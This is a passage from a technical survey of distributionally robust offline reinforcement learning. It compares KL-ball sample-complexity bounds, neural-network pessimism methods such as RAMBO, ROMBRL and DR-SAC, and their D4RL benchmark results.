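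The product p̂n is the number of times the rarest recorded next state occurred. An action that failed once in 1,000 trials therefore gets about the same penalty as an action tried only once. If the first action had never failed, its penalty before the cap would be about 32 times smaller. The single failure raises the penalty because the worst model multiplies the failure's probability, which is poorly estimated from one occurrence. The smaller penalty is safe only if the data would almost certainly have included any failure that can happen, so the theorem has a separate condition to ensure this.

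The theorem's penalty is severe. It stays at its maximum until the rarest next state at a state-action pair has occurred about 5,200 times, assuming c = 1, ρ = 0.1, γ = 0.9, 100 states, a million transitions and a 5 per cent failure probability.

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on a game in which a gambler bets on coin flips and wins by reaching a balance of 50. The coin landed heads 60 per cent of the time, and ρ was 0.1. With 100 samples for every combination of state, action and time step, DRVI-LCB came closer to the best robust value than the same method without the penalty, whatever the starting balance. It also did better when trained on recorded games of random play, especially when there were few of them. In a separate test, which varied the probability of heads, policies trained with ρ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.2 won more often than the ordinary optimal policy once that probability fell below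 about 0.5, but the ordinary policy did best near 0.6. Both outcomes of the coin are common, so the game doesn't show how the method performs when some transitions are rare.

### Coverage and the rarest transition

DRVI-LCB finds an ε-optimal policy once the number of transitions exceeds, up to logarithmic factors,

S C_rob / ( p_π (1−γ)⁴ ρ² ε² ) + 1 / ( d_min p_data )

Here S is the number of states. Halving ε takes four times as much data, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as much.

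C_rob is a coverage coefficient. For each state-action pair and each model in the ball around P*, take the frequency with which the best robust policy visits the pair, capped at 1/S, and divide it by the pair's frequency in the data. C_rob is the largest of these ratios. The data come from the unchanged environment but must cover the states that the policy would reach in a changed one. Suppose a step fails 10 per cent of the time. At ρ = 0.1, the worst model raises this to 26 per cent, so the policy visits the states after a failure more than two and a half times as often, and C_rob can rise by the same factor. If the data cover all pairs equally, C_rob is at most A, the number of actions.

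p_π is the smallest positive transition probability at the state-action pairs that the best robust policy visits. Suppose an action is worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it fails with probability 0.001. At ρ = 1, the worst model raises the failure probability to about 22 per cent, so the robust value is about 7.8. But 37 per cent of datasets with 1,000 trials contain no failure, and from those the agent would estimate a robust value of 10. In ordinary planning, missing the failure causes an error of only 0.01. The agent needs several thousand trials to be fairly sure of seeing at least one failure.

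In a ball that limits KL(P̂‖P), one rare observation would hardly change the worst case, but Shi and Chi's theorem doesn't cover that order.

The second term in the bound is a burn-in requirement, a minimum amount of data that does not depend on ε. Here d_min is the share of the data that comes from the rarest recorded state-action pair, and p_data is the smallest positive transition probability at any recorded pair. The term is roughly the number of transitions needed to observe every possible next state at every recorded pair. If d_min and p_data are both 0.001, it is a million before logarithmic factors. The requirement includes pairs that a good policy would never visit.

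Earlier bounds for this problem assumed that the data cover every pair, and two of them grew exponentially with the effective horizon. Shi and Chi also prove lower bounds. With less data than these, any algorithm fails on at least one of a set of constructed environments with probability at least 1/8. The required number of transitions is at least of order

S C_rob / ( (1−γ)³ ε² )  if ρ ≤ (1−γ)/20

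S C_rob / ( p_π (1−γ)² ρ² ε² )  if ρ is between ln(1/p_π) − 6 and ln(1/p_π) − 5

For the larger radii, the factor 1/p_π is therefore unavoidable, and the upper bound is too high by at most a factor of about the square of the effective horizon. For the smaller radii, the lower bound matches the rate for ordinary offline learning, but the upper bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. Both lower bounds hold only when the effective horizon is at least about 6,000 steps.

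### A second minimum, or a radius that shrinks

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also start from the fact that a ball around P̂ makes no allowance for errors in P̂. In place of a penalty, their algorithm, P2MPO, takes a second minimum. It gives each policy the score

min over P in a confidence region of { min over P′ within ρ of P of V^π(P′) }

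The confidence region is built like the ambiguity set in the total-variation version of CPPO. Its models can include next states that don't appear in the data, so an action with one successful trial no longer looks certain to succeed. Taking both minima gives the worst case over the KL balls around all plausible centres. This accounts for both estimation error and later changes without adding two KL radii, which would be invalid.

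P2MPO doesn't need counts at separate pairs, so its theory extends to some neural-network models with infinitely many states. Its bound for KL balls is weak, however. After n recorded episodes of H steps, the shortfall in robust value is at most of order

H² e^(H/λ) / ρ × √( CK / n )

where C is a coverage coefficient, K measures the size of the model class, and λ is a positive constant from an extra assumption about the dual variable. The amount of data needed grows with the square of e^(H/λ). In a single step with next states worth 10 and 0 and a failure probability of 10 per cent, the corresponding factor is about 3 at ρ = 0.1 and 20 at ρ = 1, so its square is about 10 and 400. If the inner ball uses total variation, neither the exponential nor the 1/ρ appears.

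Blanchet and colleagues note that with finitely many states, Shi and Chi's techniques could replace the exponential with a dependence on the probabilities of the rarest state-action pair and transition. With infinitely many states, that dependence causes problems too, and the paper leaves open whether a KL bound can avoid both it and the exponential. P2MPO is also hard to compute because its confidence region sets one limit for the whole dataset, so ordinary robust dynamic programming can't be used.

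Wang, Xiong and Zou (2023), in *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shrink the radius at each state-action pair as the number of transitions there grows, so the set is wide where data are scarce. They use neither a penalty nor a second minimum. At a pair with no data, the set contains every distribution, and the agent assumes a reward of zero. They also have a different target, which is a high value in P* itself, with no allowance for later changes.

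Their first set is a total variation ball that contains P* with high probability. The agent then needs about S²C/((1−γ)⁴ε²) transitions, where C is a coverage coefficient for the comparator policy. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach and extends it to linear models. The theorem by Wang, Xiong and Zou includes explicit constants, so we can calculate a sample size. With 100 states, 10 actions, C = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the agent needs nearly a trillion transitions to guarantee a shortfall below 1 on a scale that runs to 10.

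The second set contains the models P whose chi-squared divergence from P̂, the average under P̂ of (P/P̂ − 1)², is at most a constant times a logarithm divided by n. It need not contain P*. Taking the worst case over a ball of radius R lowers the value of the next step by at most √R standard deviations. With R of order 1/n, this reduction is about the sampling error of an average, which is enough to avoid overestimating the value of the chosen policy. A set guaranteed to contain P* needs a radius that grows with the number of states. Using the smaller set reduces the amount of data needed to about SC/((1−γ)³ε²), the best possible order for ordinary offline learning.

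This ball, like the one for KL(P‖P̂), contains no models with unrecorded next states, so it gives no protection after a single successful trial. The theorem excludes that case with a burn-in condition, which implies that the expected number of transitions at every recorded pair is at least of the order of the effective horizon. In tests on a random 30-state environment and a small grid world, Wang, Xiong and Zou found that their method and a penalty method needed similar amounts of data to reach the best policy. Planning in the fitted model alone converged much more slowly and sometimes to a worse policy.

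| Method | What it guarantees | Protection against scarce data | Main cost in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRVI-LCB | robust value within ρ of P* | penalty | 1/p_π and 1/ρ² |
| P2MPO with a KL ball | robust value within ρ of P* | second minimum | exponential in H/λ |
| Shrinking radius, chi-squared | value under P* | the radius itself | burn-in condition |

Much of the difference comes from the quantity being estimated. An ordinary one-step average weights each outcome by its probability, so a rare outcome has little effect. The worst average in a KL(P‖P̂) ball can depend heavily on the same outcome. Wang, Xiong and Zou show that an agent can do without a penalty when the environment stays the same, but not that DRVI-LCB's penalty is unnecessary, because a radius that shrinks to zero gives no protection against later changes. They mention that KL could replace total variation in their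 first set, but prove no theorem for it.

### Recovering the ordinary rate

Shi and Chi's upper bound must be far too high at small radii. As ρ approaches zero, the ball shrinks to a single model and the task becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, which takes about SA/((1−γ)³ε²) samples if the agent can sample all state-action pairs equally. We call this the ordinary rate. The bound instead grows without limit, because it multiplies the largest relative error by the largest possible λ. But when λ is large, the weights e^(−V/λ) are almost the same for every next state, so the errors in the individual probabilities nearly cancel because they sum to zero.

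*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) proves a bound of SA/(p_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) that holds for every radius ρ and does not depend on it. Here p_min is the smallest positive transition probability in P*. The bound applies to sets in which the actions at each state share a budget. The paper motivates these sets with the example of a shop that orders stock. A separate ball for each state-action pair would let the worst model assign low demand to large orders and high demand to small ones, although customers don't know how much the shop ordered.

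In November 2026, Wang, Bastian and colleagues proved a much lower bound for per-pair balls. For ρ up to 1, ordinary robust value iteration needs, up to constants and logarithms,

SA/((1−γ)³ε²) × ( min{ e^(2ρ/p_min), 1 + 2√ρ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √ρ/(1−γ) )

If ρ is below both p_min and (1−γ)², the second factor is less than 9, so the ordinary rate applies. The proof bounds the statistical error using the variance of the value under the worst model. When the ball is small, this variance is close to the ordinary variance.

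The table gives the bounds as multiples of the ordinary rate for γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, assuming equal coverage of all pairs and omitting logarithms and unspecified constants.

| Radius ρ | DRVI-LCB upper bound | 2025 upper bound | November 2026 upper bound | November 2026 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 trillion | 10,000 | 2 | none at this horizon |
| 0.01 | 100 million | 10,000 | 17 | 1 |
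| 0.1 | 1 million | 10,000 | 96 | 11 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 270 |

A radius of 0.0001 allows the probability of heads for a fair coin to change by only 0.7 percentage points. So when the horizon is long, a radius small enough to require almost no extra data provides only slight robustness. At ρ = 1, the lower bound is about 270 times the ordinary rate, so the problem itself requires the extra data.

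Some of this data requirement comes from the choice of KL. Wang, Bastian and colleagues cite an earlier result that the corresponding rate for total variation balls is SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min{1/ρ, 1/(1−γ)}. This never exceeds the ordinary rate and is about 50 times smaller at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5. Although the two kinds of radius are on different scales, a total variation ball can make the learning problem easier, unlike a KL ball of moderate size, which makes it harder.

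The new lower bound is less complete than the paper suggests. For radii ρ below 1−γ, it relies on Shi and Chi's result, which holds only for ρ up to (1−γ)/20 and very long horizons. The upper and lower bounds also remain far apart when some transitions are very rare. According to the introduction, their ratio is at most max{1/(1−γ), (1−γ)/p_min}, which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.0001. But the paper's tables give a ratio of √ρ/p_min for ρ just below 1−γ, which is about 1,000 for the same values.

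### The worst path, and sampling on request

When ρ reaches ln(1/p_min), the agent plans for the worst possible path, and the amount of data it needs no longer depends on ε. Wang, Bastian and colleagues take the sample size from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025). That paper studies agents that maximise the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes at each step. If τ is smaller than p_min, only the worst possible next state matters, and about SA/p_min samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors.

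ε drops out because the agent only has to learn which next states are possible. Once it has seen them all, its worst-path value is exact. Suppose an environment has 1,000 state-action pairs and 10,000 possible transitions, each with a probability of at least 0.01. About 1,200 draws at every pair will find all of them with 95 per cent probability. Just below the threshold, the worst value still depends on the exact probabilities, and the requirement grows with 1/ε² again. The worst-path problem needs less data because its objective ignores how likely each outcome is.

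The November 2026 bounds all assume a generative model, a simulator from which the agent can draw as many independent next states as it wants at any state-action pair. Deng and colleagues make the same assumption. An offline learner cannot request samples. In the example, it would need 1.2 million transitions spread evenly over the pairs, but a log of that length from one old policy might contain hundreds of thousands at a few pairs and none at many others. Robust value iteration alone doesn't protect the agent at pairs with little or no data, so an offline agent would still need a penalty or a second minimum there. Wang, Bastian and colleagues do not extend their bounds to offline data, so the factor 1/ρ² remains in Shi and Chi's guarantee for partial coverage. That factor probably reflects the method of proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

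## Algorithms that approximate the worst case with neural networks

Dynamic programming can find the worst model exactly if there are few states and each state-action pair has its own KL limit. No practical method does this for neural-network models, so researchers use approximations that take less computation but all lose some of the theoretical guarantees.

### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

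Let φ be the weights of a network that defines the transition model P_φ. To find a policy's pessimistic value under ROMBRL's shared budget, the agent has to minimize V^π(P_φ) over all φ that keep P_φ in the ambiguity set. A network can have millions of weights, and estimating V^π(P_φ) for a single φ takes many simulated rollouts. The shared budget also prevents the agent from using the robust Bellman equation instead. The agent would have to repeat the minimization every time the policy changed.

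Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the weights in the direction that lowers the objective fastest, and it can stop at a model that is far from the worst. Suppose a robot drops its load only if its main grip and its backup grip both fail. Success is worth 10 and a drop is worth 0. Half the data come from each grip, and neither has ever failed. With failure probabilities q₁ and q₂, the value is 10(1 − q₁q₂). With ρ = 0.5, the worst model sets both probabilities to about 39 per cent, and the value falls to about 8.5. At P̂ both probabilities are zero, and raising only one of them increases the divergence but leaves the value at 10. Gradient descent on the value plus any fixed multiple of the divergence therefore stays at P̂, and the agent concludes that the plan is worth 10 even in the worst case.

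### Reward penalties and pessimistic simulators

The first neural-network methods avoided searching for the worst-case model. MOPO (Yu et al., 2020) plans in the fitted model but subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain. Chen, Xu and colleagues describe a common way to measure this uncertainty, which is to train an ensemble of networks on the same data from different starting weights. The penalty is large where the networks' predictions disagree.

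A penalty can reproduce an ambiguity set exactly for a fixed policy. Let P_w be the worst model for that policy and V(s′) the value of continuing from s′ in P_w. Define

b(s,a) = γ ( E_P̂[V(s′)] − E_P_w[V(s′)] )

Then

r(s,a) + γ E_P_w[V(s′)] = r(s,a) − b(s,a) + γ E_P̂[V(s′)]

so evaluating the policy in P̂ with the reward r − b gives the same values as evaluating it in P_w with the original reward. For a total variation ball of radius δ at each pair, b is at most γδ times the gap between the highest and lowest values of V. For a small KL ball, b is about γ√(2ρ) times the standard deviation of V under P̂. In both cases the penalty multiplies the possible size of the model's error by the cost of an error at that point.

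MOPO's penalty depends only on the uncertainty. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, and a second action leads to one of two rooms that are each worth 9. For a KL(P‖P̂) ball with ρ = 0.1, the first action's penalty is about 1.6γ and the second's is zero. If the ensemble disagrees equally about both actions, MOPO gives them the same penalty. But the agent can compute MOPO's penalty without knowing the policy or searching for a worst model. Uehara and Sun note that constructing a valid penalty is difficult.

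*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that P̂ is within a total variation distance δ of the true model there. The simulator follows P̂ at known pairs and sends the agent from unknown pairs to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a large negative reward at every step. If that reward is the lowest possible, the simulator is the worst case over a set that allows only P̂ at known pairs and any outcome at unknown ones.

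With rewards between −1 and 1, an exact planner and a known starting distribution, the shortfall against the best policy is at most

4γδ/(1−γ)² + 2/(1−γ) × E[γ^T]

where T is the number of steps before the best policy reaches an unknown pair. At γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1.3 if that takes 500 steps and about 121 if it takes 50, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any offline algorithm loses almost as much from missing data. The first term is more troublesome. With δ = 0.01 it is about 396, which is larger than the whole scale.

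In practice, the agent cannot compute the distance to the true model. Kidambi and colleagues therefore call a state-action pair unknown when any two networks in an ensemble make predictions that differ by more than a tuned threshold. Nothing connects this threshold to δ, and a pair counts as known if all the networks make the same mistake on it.

### Training the model against the policy

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) argue in *RAMBO-RL* that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable, and they change the transition model instead of the reward. They describe MOPO and MOReL as changing only the reward, but MOReL also redirects transitions to a HALT state, which has the same effect as one large penalty.

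RAMBO aims at the ambiguity set from the total-variation version of CPPO. To look for the worst model, it uses the gradient

∇V^π(P_φ) = E[ ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) ) ∇ log P_φ(s′, r | s, a) ]

where Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. The average runs over rollouts of the current policy in the current model. The bracket is positive for outcomes that are better than expected and negative for worse ones. Moving against this gradient makes good outcomes less likely and bad ones more likely. This is the usual method for training a policy with the sign reversed, and with the next state in place of the action.

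Without discounting, the bracket for the action that leads to 10 with probability 0.9 and to 0 otherwise is +1 for the good outcome and −9 for the bad one. If the model stores the log-odds of success, the gradient is 0.9, and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the success probability from 0.9 to about 0.892.

Training starts from P̂ and repeats a cycle. The agent simulates rollouts of two or five steps from recorded states. It uses these and the recorded data to train the policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates values. It then adjusts the model to lower

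w × V^π(P_φ) − average log-likelihood of the data under P_φ

where w is a fixed weight. The likelihood term keeps the model accurate where there are data. Elsewhere the value term dominates, so the model becomes pessimistic there. Rigter and colleagues set w to either 0.0003 or 0 depending on the dataset, and 0 turns the pessimism off.

RAMBO's loss doesn't match the set in the theorem, because it has no threshold and, for simplicity, uses the log-likelihood in place of the total variation distance. When the model class is unrestricted, the drop in average log-likelihood from P̂ to P equals the average KL(P̂‖P), so the loss is closer to a KL constraint than to a total variation one. The proof shows that the worst value over the exact total variation set is a lower bound, but it doesn't cover the model that training reaches.

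A fixed weight would normally make the effective radius depend on the scale of the rewards. RAMBO prevents this by rescaling the bracketed terms in each batch of transitions to a standard deviation of 1. However, this also removes information about how much the outcomes differ in value. If all outcomes in a batch are almost equally good, the small differences between them change the model as much as large differences would.

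Because training starts from P̂, the pessimism builds up gradually. To test whether this helps, Rigter and colleagues compared RAMBO with COMBO on a problem with one state dimension and one action dimension. COMBO directly lowers the estimated values of actions unlike those in the data. Throughout training, its value estimates had local peaks where the policy could get stuck. RAMBO's average reward over 20 runs was 1.49, compared with 1.41 for COMBO.

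### The policy as leader and the model as follower

RAMBO updates the policy as if the model would stay the same, although the model will then adapt to the new policy. Chen, Xu and colleagues try to correct this in ROMBRL. They treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy, with weights θ, is the leader, and the model is the follower. The follower lowers the Lagrangian

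L(θ, φ, λ) = V(θ, φ) + λ [ average KL(P̂‖P_φ) − ρ ]

where V(θ, φ) is the policy's value in the model. After each model update, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η_λ [ average KL(P̂‖P_φ) − ρ ] }

Here η_λ is the multiplier's learning rate. The multiplier rises while the model is outside the ambiguity set, which pulls the model back towards P̂, and falls while the model is inside.

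The policy then climbs the full derivative of its value, including the part that comes from the model's response φ*(θ):

dV/dθ = ∂V/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂V/∂φ

RAMBO uses only the first term. For a fixed multiplier, the response satisfies ∂L/∂φ = 0, and differentiating this condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

ROMBRL adds a correction for the change in the multiplier.

A small example shows what the second term does. A robot chooses a speed θ, and the model sets how slippery the floor is, φ, so that the value is θ − θφ. With divergence φ² and λ fixed at 1, the follower minimises θ − θφ + φ², so its response is φ = θ/2. If the policy update ignores this response, it raises θ as long as 1 − φ is positive and stops at θ = 2, where the value is zero. If the update accounts for the response, it maximises θ − θ²/2 and stops at θ = 1, where the value is 0.5.

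ROMBRL's ambiguity set, however, has a fixed limit. If φ² can be at most 0.25, the worst slipperiness is 0.5 at every speed, so the policy has no change in the model to anticipate. In larger problems the worst model can change with the policy, but only along the boundary of the set. At the worst point of the boundary, small moves along it leave the value unchanged. If the worst model is unique, the second term is therefore zero, a result known as the envelope theorem. Substituting the conditions for an exact worst model into ROMBRL's update also makes this term zero. The term can matter only while the model is not yet the worst one for the current policy.

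Chen, Xu and colleagues tested the updates on a D4RL dataset for a simulated walking robot. Simple alternation did worst, adding the extra term with a fixed multiplier λ helped slightly, and the full method did much better. They attribute this gain to the way the full method anticipates changes in the constraint. But the full method was also the only version that adjusted λ during training, so the gain may have come from holding the divergence near ρ. Testing simple alternation with an adjustable λ would distinguish between the two explanations.

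The three learning rates must satisfy

model ≫ multiplier ≫ policy

so that the model has nearly settled on its response before the policy moves again. In a test on the hopper-medium-replay dataset, the policy learned well with a model rate of 0.01 and a policy rate of 0.0001. When both rates were 0.01, its score collapsed to about 3.

### Shortcuts for the second derivatives

The extra term requires the inverse of ∂²L/∂φ², a matrix with one row and one column for every weight in the model. For a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries and take up about four terabytes. ROMBRL uses two shortcuts to avoid building it.

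The first replaces each second derivative of a log-probability with a product of first derivatives:

∇² log P_φ ≈ −(∇ log P_φ)(∇ log P_φ)ᵀ

The product on the right, without the minus sign, is the Fisher information matrix. Both sides have the same average when the transitions come from P_φ. The KL part of L uses transitions from P̂, so the replacement is accurate only when P_φ is close to P̂, that is, when the model is only slightly pessimistic.

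In the value part, each transition is weighted by the return that follows it, and the two averages differ. Chen, Xu and colleagues argue that the error is negligible when rewards are rare, but their derivation treats the expected later reward as independent of the next state. For example, a transition may earn nothing itself but lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. If φ is the log-odds of the good state, the true second derivative of the value is about −0.72, whereas the approximation gives 0. Rare rewards therefore don't guarantee a negligible error. The error affects only the extra term, not the ordinary policy gradient.

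The second shortcut is the Woodbury identity, a standard formula from linear algebra. ROMBRL estimates the matrix from m simulated rollouts and M single transitions. The estimate is a multiple of the identity matrix plus products of thin matrices with m or M columns. For a matrix of this form, the identity reduces the problem to inverting small matrices with m or M rows. If the policy has N_θ weights and the model N_φ, the cost per update falls from the order of

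mN_θ + MN_φ² + N_φ^ω, with ω between 2 and 2.373

to the order of

mN_θ + M²N_φ

With a million model weights and M = 100, the term MN_φ² is 10¹⁴ and M²N_φ is 10¹⁰. In tests on one graphics processor, ROMBRL took 32 milliseconds per training epoch, compared with 28 for RAMBO and 18 for MOBILE, which uses ensemble penalties. All three used about 1.6 gigabytes of memory.

The experiments use a further modified version that simulates short rollouts from recorded states and uses a learned value for the rest of the return. It also reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates and masks the gradient from transitions that have become too outdated.

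### Local convergence and the global guarantee

Chen, Xu and colleagues take their convergence result from earlier work on Stackelberg games by Fiez and colleagues. If training starts close enough to a local equilibrium, the updates converge to it with probability one. A local equilibrium is a pair of policy and model that neither side can improve on with a small change, given how the follower responds. The theorem requires unbiased gradient estimates and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, but the Fisher shortcut, the learned values and the inversion of a noisy matrix all bias ROMBRL's estimates.

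The theorem on the quality of ROMBRL's policy requires a global solution of the max-min problem. Local convergence allows failures like the one with the two grips. In that example, ROMBRL's multiplier would fall while the model was well inside the set, which would weaken the pull back to P̂. But the value still has zero slope at P̂, so the model could stay there, and the agent would then overvalue the plan. In a large network, there is no practical way to check how far a trained model is from the worst one.

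### A second network that distorts the predictions

In ROMBRL and RAMBO, the network that makes the predictions also becomes pessimistic. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2024), in *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model*, keep these jobs apart. Their algorithm, RMBPO, trains the fitted model on real transitions as usual. A second network receives the state, the action and the Gaussian that the fitted model predicts, and outputs a distorted Gaussian. The policy trains on rollouts of the distorted model. The second network minimises

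average KL(P‖P̂) + w × average of [ r + γV(s′) ]

where P is the distorted model and w is a fixed weight. KL(P‖P̂) has a simple formula because both distributions are Gaussian.

Suppose the state has one dimension, the predicted standard deviation is σ, and the bracket rises by v for each unit of s′. The best distortion then shifts the mean by wvσ² in the harmful direction and leaves the variance unchanged. With v = 10, σ = 0.1 and w = 1, the shift is 0.1, or one standard deviation, and the divergence is 0.5. Doubling w doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. The model moves furthest where the value is steep and the prediction is uncertain, so no single radius corresponds to a given w. Herremans and colleagues define a KL set with a fixed limit, but their algorithm does not enforce it.

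RMBPO also takes the average over the states that the policy visits in simulation, rather than over the recorded data as ROMBRL does. It can do this because it works online, where the agent keeps collecting real transitions and refitting P̂. It aims to prepare the policy for changes in the environment, such as a heavier robot or a more slippery floor, and does not address gaps in a fixed dataset.

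On the simulated hopper, Herremans and colleagues found that the second network changed the predictions so that the torso rotated faster, the joints used for control moved more slowly, and forward speed fell. All three changes make the task harder, but Herremans and colleagues say more examination is needed to confirm that the model is truly pessimistic. They prove no bound on the policy's value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, a later version listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents the same algorithm and adds comparisons with other robust methods.

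### The worst member of an ensemble

Robust Regularized Policy Iteration (RRPI) doesn't train an adversary at all. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, fit an ensemble of Gaussian networks to the data by maximum likelihood. At each state-action pair, the agent uses the member that gives the lowest value:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min over members P_i of E_P_i[ β ln E_μ[ e^(Q(s′,a′)/β) ] ]

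Here μ is the policy from the previous round and β is a positive constant. The expression β ln E_μ[…] is the highest value any policy π can reach from s′ after β × KL(π‖μ) is subtracted. This KL term keeps the new policy close to the old one and does not constrain the transition model. The new policy's action probabilities are the old ones multiplied by e^(Q/β) and rescaled to add up to one. If two actions were equally likely under μ and their values differ by 1, the better one gets a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and more than 0.999 at β = 0.1.

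Lin and colleagues prove that each sweep of this equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They also prove that the policy's worst value never falls from one round to the next. Keeping the old policy incurs no KL penalty, so the best penalised worst value is at least the old policy's worst value. The penalty is never negative, so the new policy's worst value without the penalty is at least that high.

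These results hold for exact updates over a given ambiguity set and do not show that an ensemble is a good ambiguity set. The ensemble's size as a set depends on how much the networks disagree, not on a radius the designer chooses. Even if the members' errors are independent, adding members lowers the minimum only slowly, as with the optimizer's curse. The true model will rarely be in the ensemble, so the lowest value among its members is not a proven lower bound on the true value.

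Choosing a separate member at every pair also makes the set rectangular. Suppose each member is based on a different estimate of the floor's friction. The worst case can then combine low friction at one step with high friction at the next, although the real floor has a single value. With ten members and 100 pairs, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations. When Lin and colleagues used a randomly chosen member instead of the worst one, scores fell on all 18 datasets.

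### Learning the dual variable

For the per-pair KL(P‖P̂) ball, the dual formula turns the search for the worst distribution into a search for one number, λ. *DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adapts this formula to continuous actions. It builds on soft actor-critic, which trains a policy and a critic together and gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly.

Searching for λ separately at every recorded pair would be slow, so DR-SAC trains a network g(s,a) to output it. The network maximises the average over the data of

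−g ln E_P̂[ e^(−V(s′)/g) ] − gρ

Cui and colleagues prove that the best function g reaches the same average as a separate search at each state-action pair. In their pendulum tests, the learned version trained in less than 2 per cent of the time the exact version took and was about as robust or more so. On three other tasks, DR-SAC took about 2 to 2.6 times as long to train as ordinary soft actor-critic.

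A badly trained g makes the agent too cautious, which is less dangerous than the overconfidence caused by a badly trained adversary that searches for the worst model, as in RAMBO or ROMBRL. The dual is a maximum over λ, so a poor choice of λ gives a value that is too low. In the example with next states worth 10 and 0, the best λ at ρ = 0.1 is 8.81 and gives a value of 7.4, while λ = 5 gives about 7.0 and λ = 20 gives about 6.7.

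The average under P̂ is harder to estimate. A continuous dataset usually has one recorded next state per pair, and with a single sample the formula reduces to V(s′) − λρ, which is highest at λ = 0, where the pessimism disappears. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates random samples similar to its training data, and draws several next states from it for each pair. The estimate is still too high on average, because the formula takes the logarithm of a sample mean. With ten draws, an outcome with a probability of 1 per cent is missing about 90 per cent of the time, and the worst case then cannot include it.

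DR-SAC, like Shi and Chi's method without its penalty, guards against changes in the environment but not against scarce data. It trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates, though, which adds some caution where those estimates differ. Cui and colleagues prove that the exact procedure converges to the best robust policy, but the proof assumes a finite number of actions.

### What each algorithm constrains

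The table lists each algorithm's constraint and the main step its theory does not cover. In the third column, P is the pessimistic model.

| Algorithm | What it constrains or changes | Distance | What it leaves out of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | the reward, where the model is uncertain | none | whether the practical penalty covers the model's error |
| MOReL | transitions at unknown pairs | total variation in theory, ensemble disagreement in practice | the link between the threshold and the true error |
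| RAMBO | the model, on average over the data | total variation in theory, log-likelihood in practice | the fixed weight and the local search for the worst model |
| ROMBRL | the model, on average over the data | KL(P̂‖P) | the local search and the biased gradients |
| RMBPO | a second model, on average over simulated states | KL(P‖P̂) | any bound on the policy's value |
| RRPI | the model, to one ensemble member per pair, and the policy, to stay near the previous one | none for the model, KL for the policy | whether the ensemble contains the true model |
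| DR-SAC | the model, separately at each pair | KL(P‖P̂) | continuous actions and errors in the generated samples |

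## Benchmark and hardware tests of pessimistic training

All the practical algorithms leave out part of the theory, so they need to be tested experimentally. Most of the experiments use D4RL's simulated robots: HalfCheetah (a runner), Hopper (a one-legged hopper) and Walker2d (a two-legged walker). A score of 0 matches a random policy, and 100 matches an expert. Each robot has several datasets. The "random" data come from a random policy and the "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains the experience the medium policy gathered while learning, and "medium-expert" mixes medium and expert data.

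### RAMBO with and without its adversary

Rigter and colleagues trained RAMBO on these twelve datasets, with five random seeds each, and tested the policies without added disturbance. RAMBO averaged 68.9. MOReL averaged about 64, and so did CQL, which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions and uses no transition model. With the adversary switched off, RAMBO averaged 57.9.

The 11-point gap probably overstates the adversary's contribution. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tested three settings in the simulator and reported the best result, but an offline agent could not use the simulator to choose its settings. The best of several noisy averages also tends to be too high. On the Walker2d medium-expert dataset, for example, the runs had a standard deviation of 20.6, so an average of five has a standard error of about 9. If all three settings were equally good and equally noisy,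 the best score would be about 8 points too high on average.

They also tested a version that chose the setting from the size and stability of the value estimates during training, then trained again. It averaged 65.5, about 8 points more than RAMBO without the adversary. On some datasets, RAMBO did best with the adversary switched off.

RAMBO was weaker on the medium-expert datasets, where it averaged 81.8 and CQL averaged 102.3. It did much worse on AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks in which a robot has to cross a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. It averaged 11 there, compared with 63 for the best method without a transition model and 20 for copying the recorded actions. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based agents may be too aggressive and run into walls, which would mean that RAMBO's pessimism was not enough to prevent this.

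### ROMBRL with noisy movements

Chen, Xu and colleagues trained ROMBRL on the same twelve datasets but tested its policies with random noise added to the environment at every step. The noise had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 per cent of the change in state.

ROMBRL averaged 77.7, compared with 70.7 for MOBILE and 55.8 for RAMBO. It scored highest on seven datasets and second highest on four. On the remaining dataset, Walker2d medium, it came third with 79.4, behind RORL (89.9) and EDAC (83.6), which don't use transition models.

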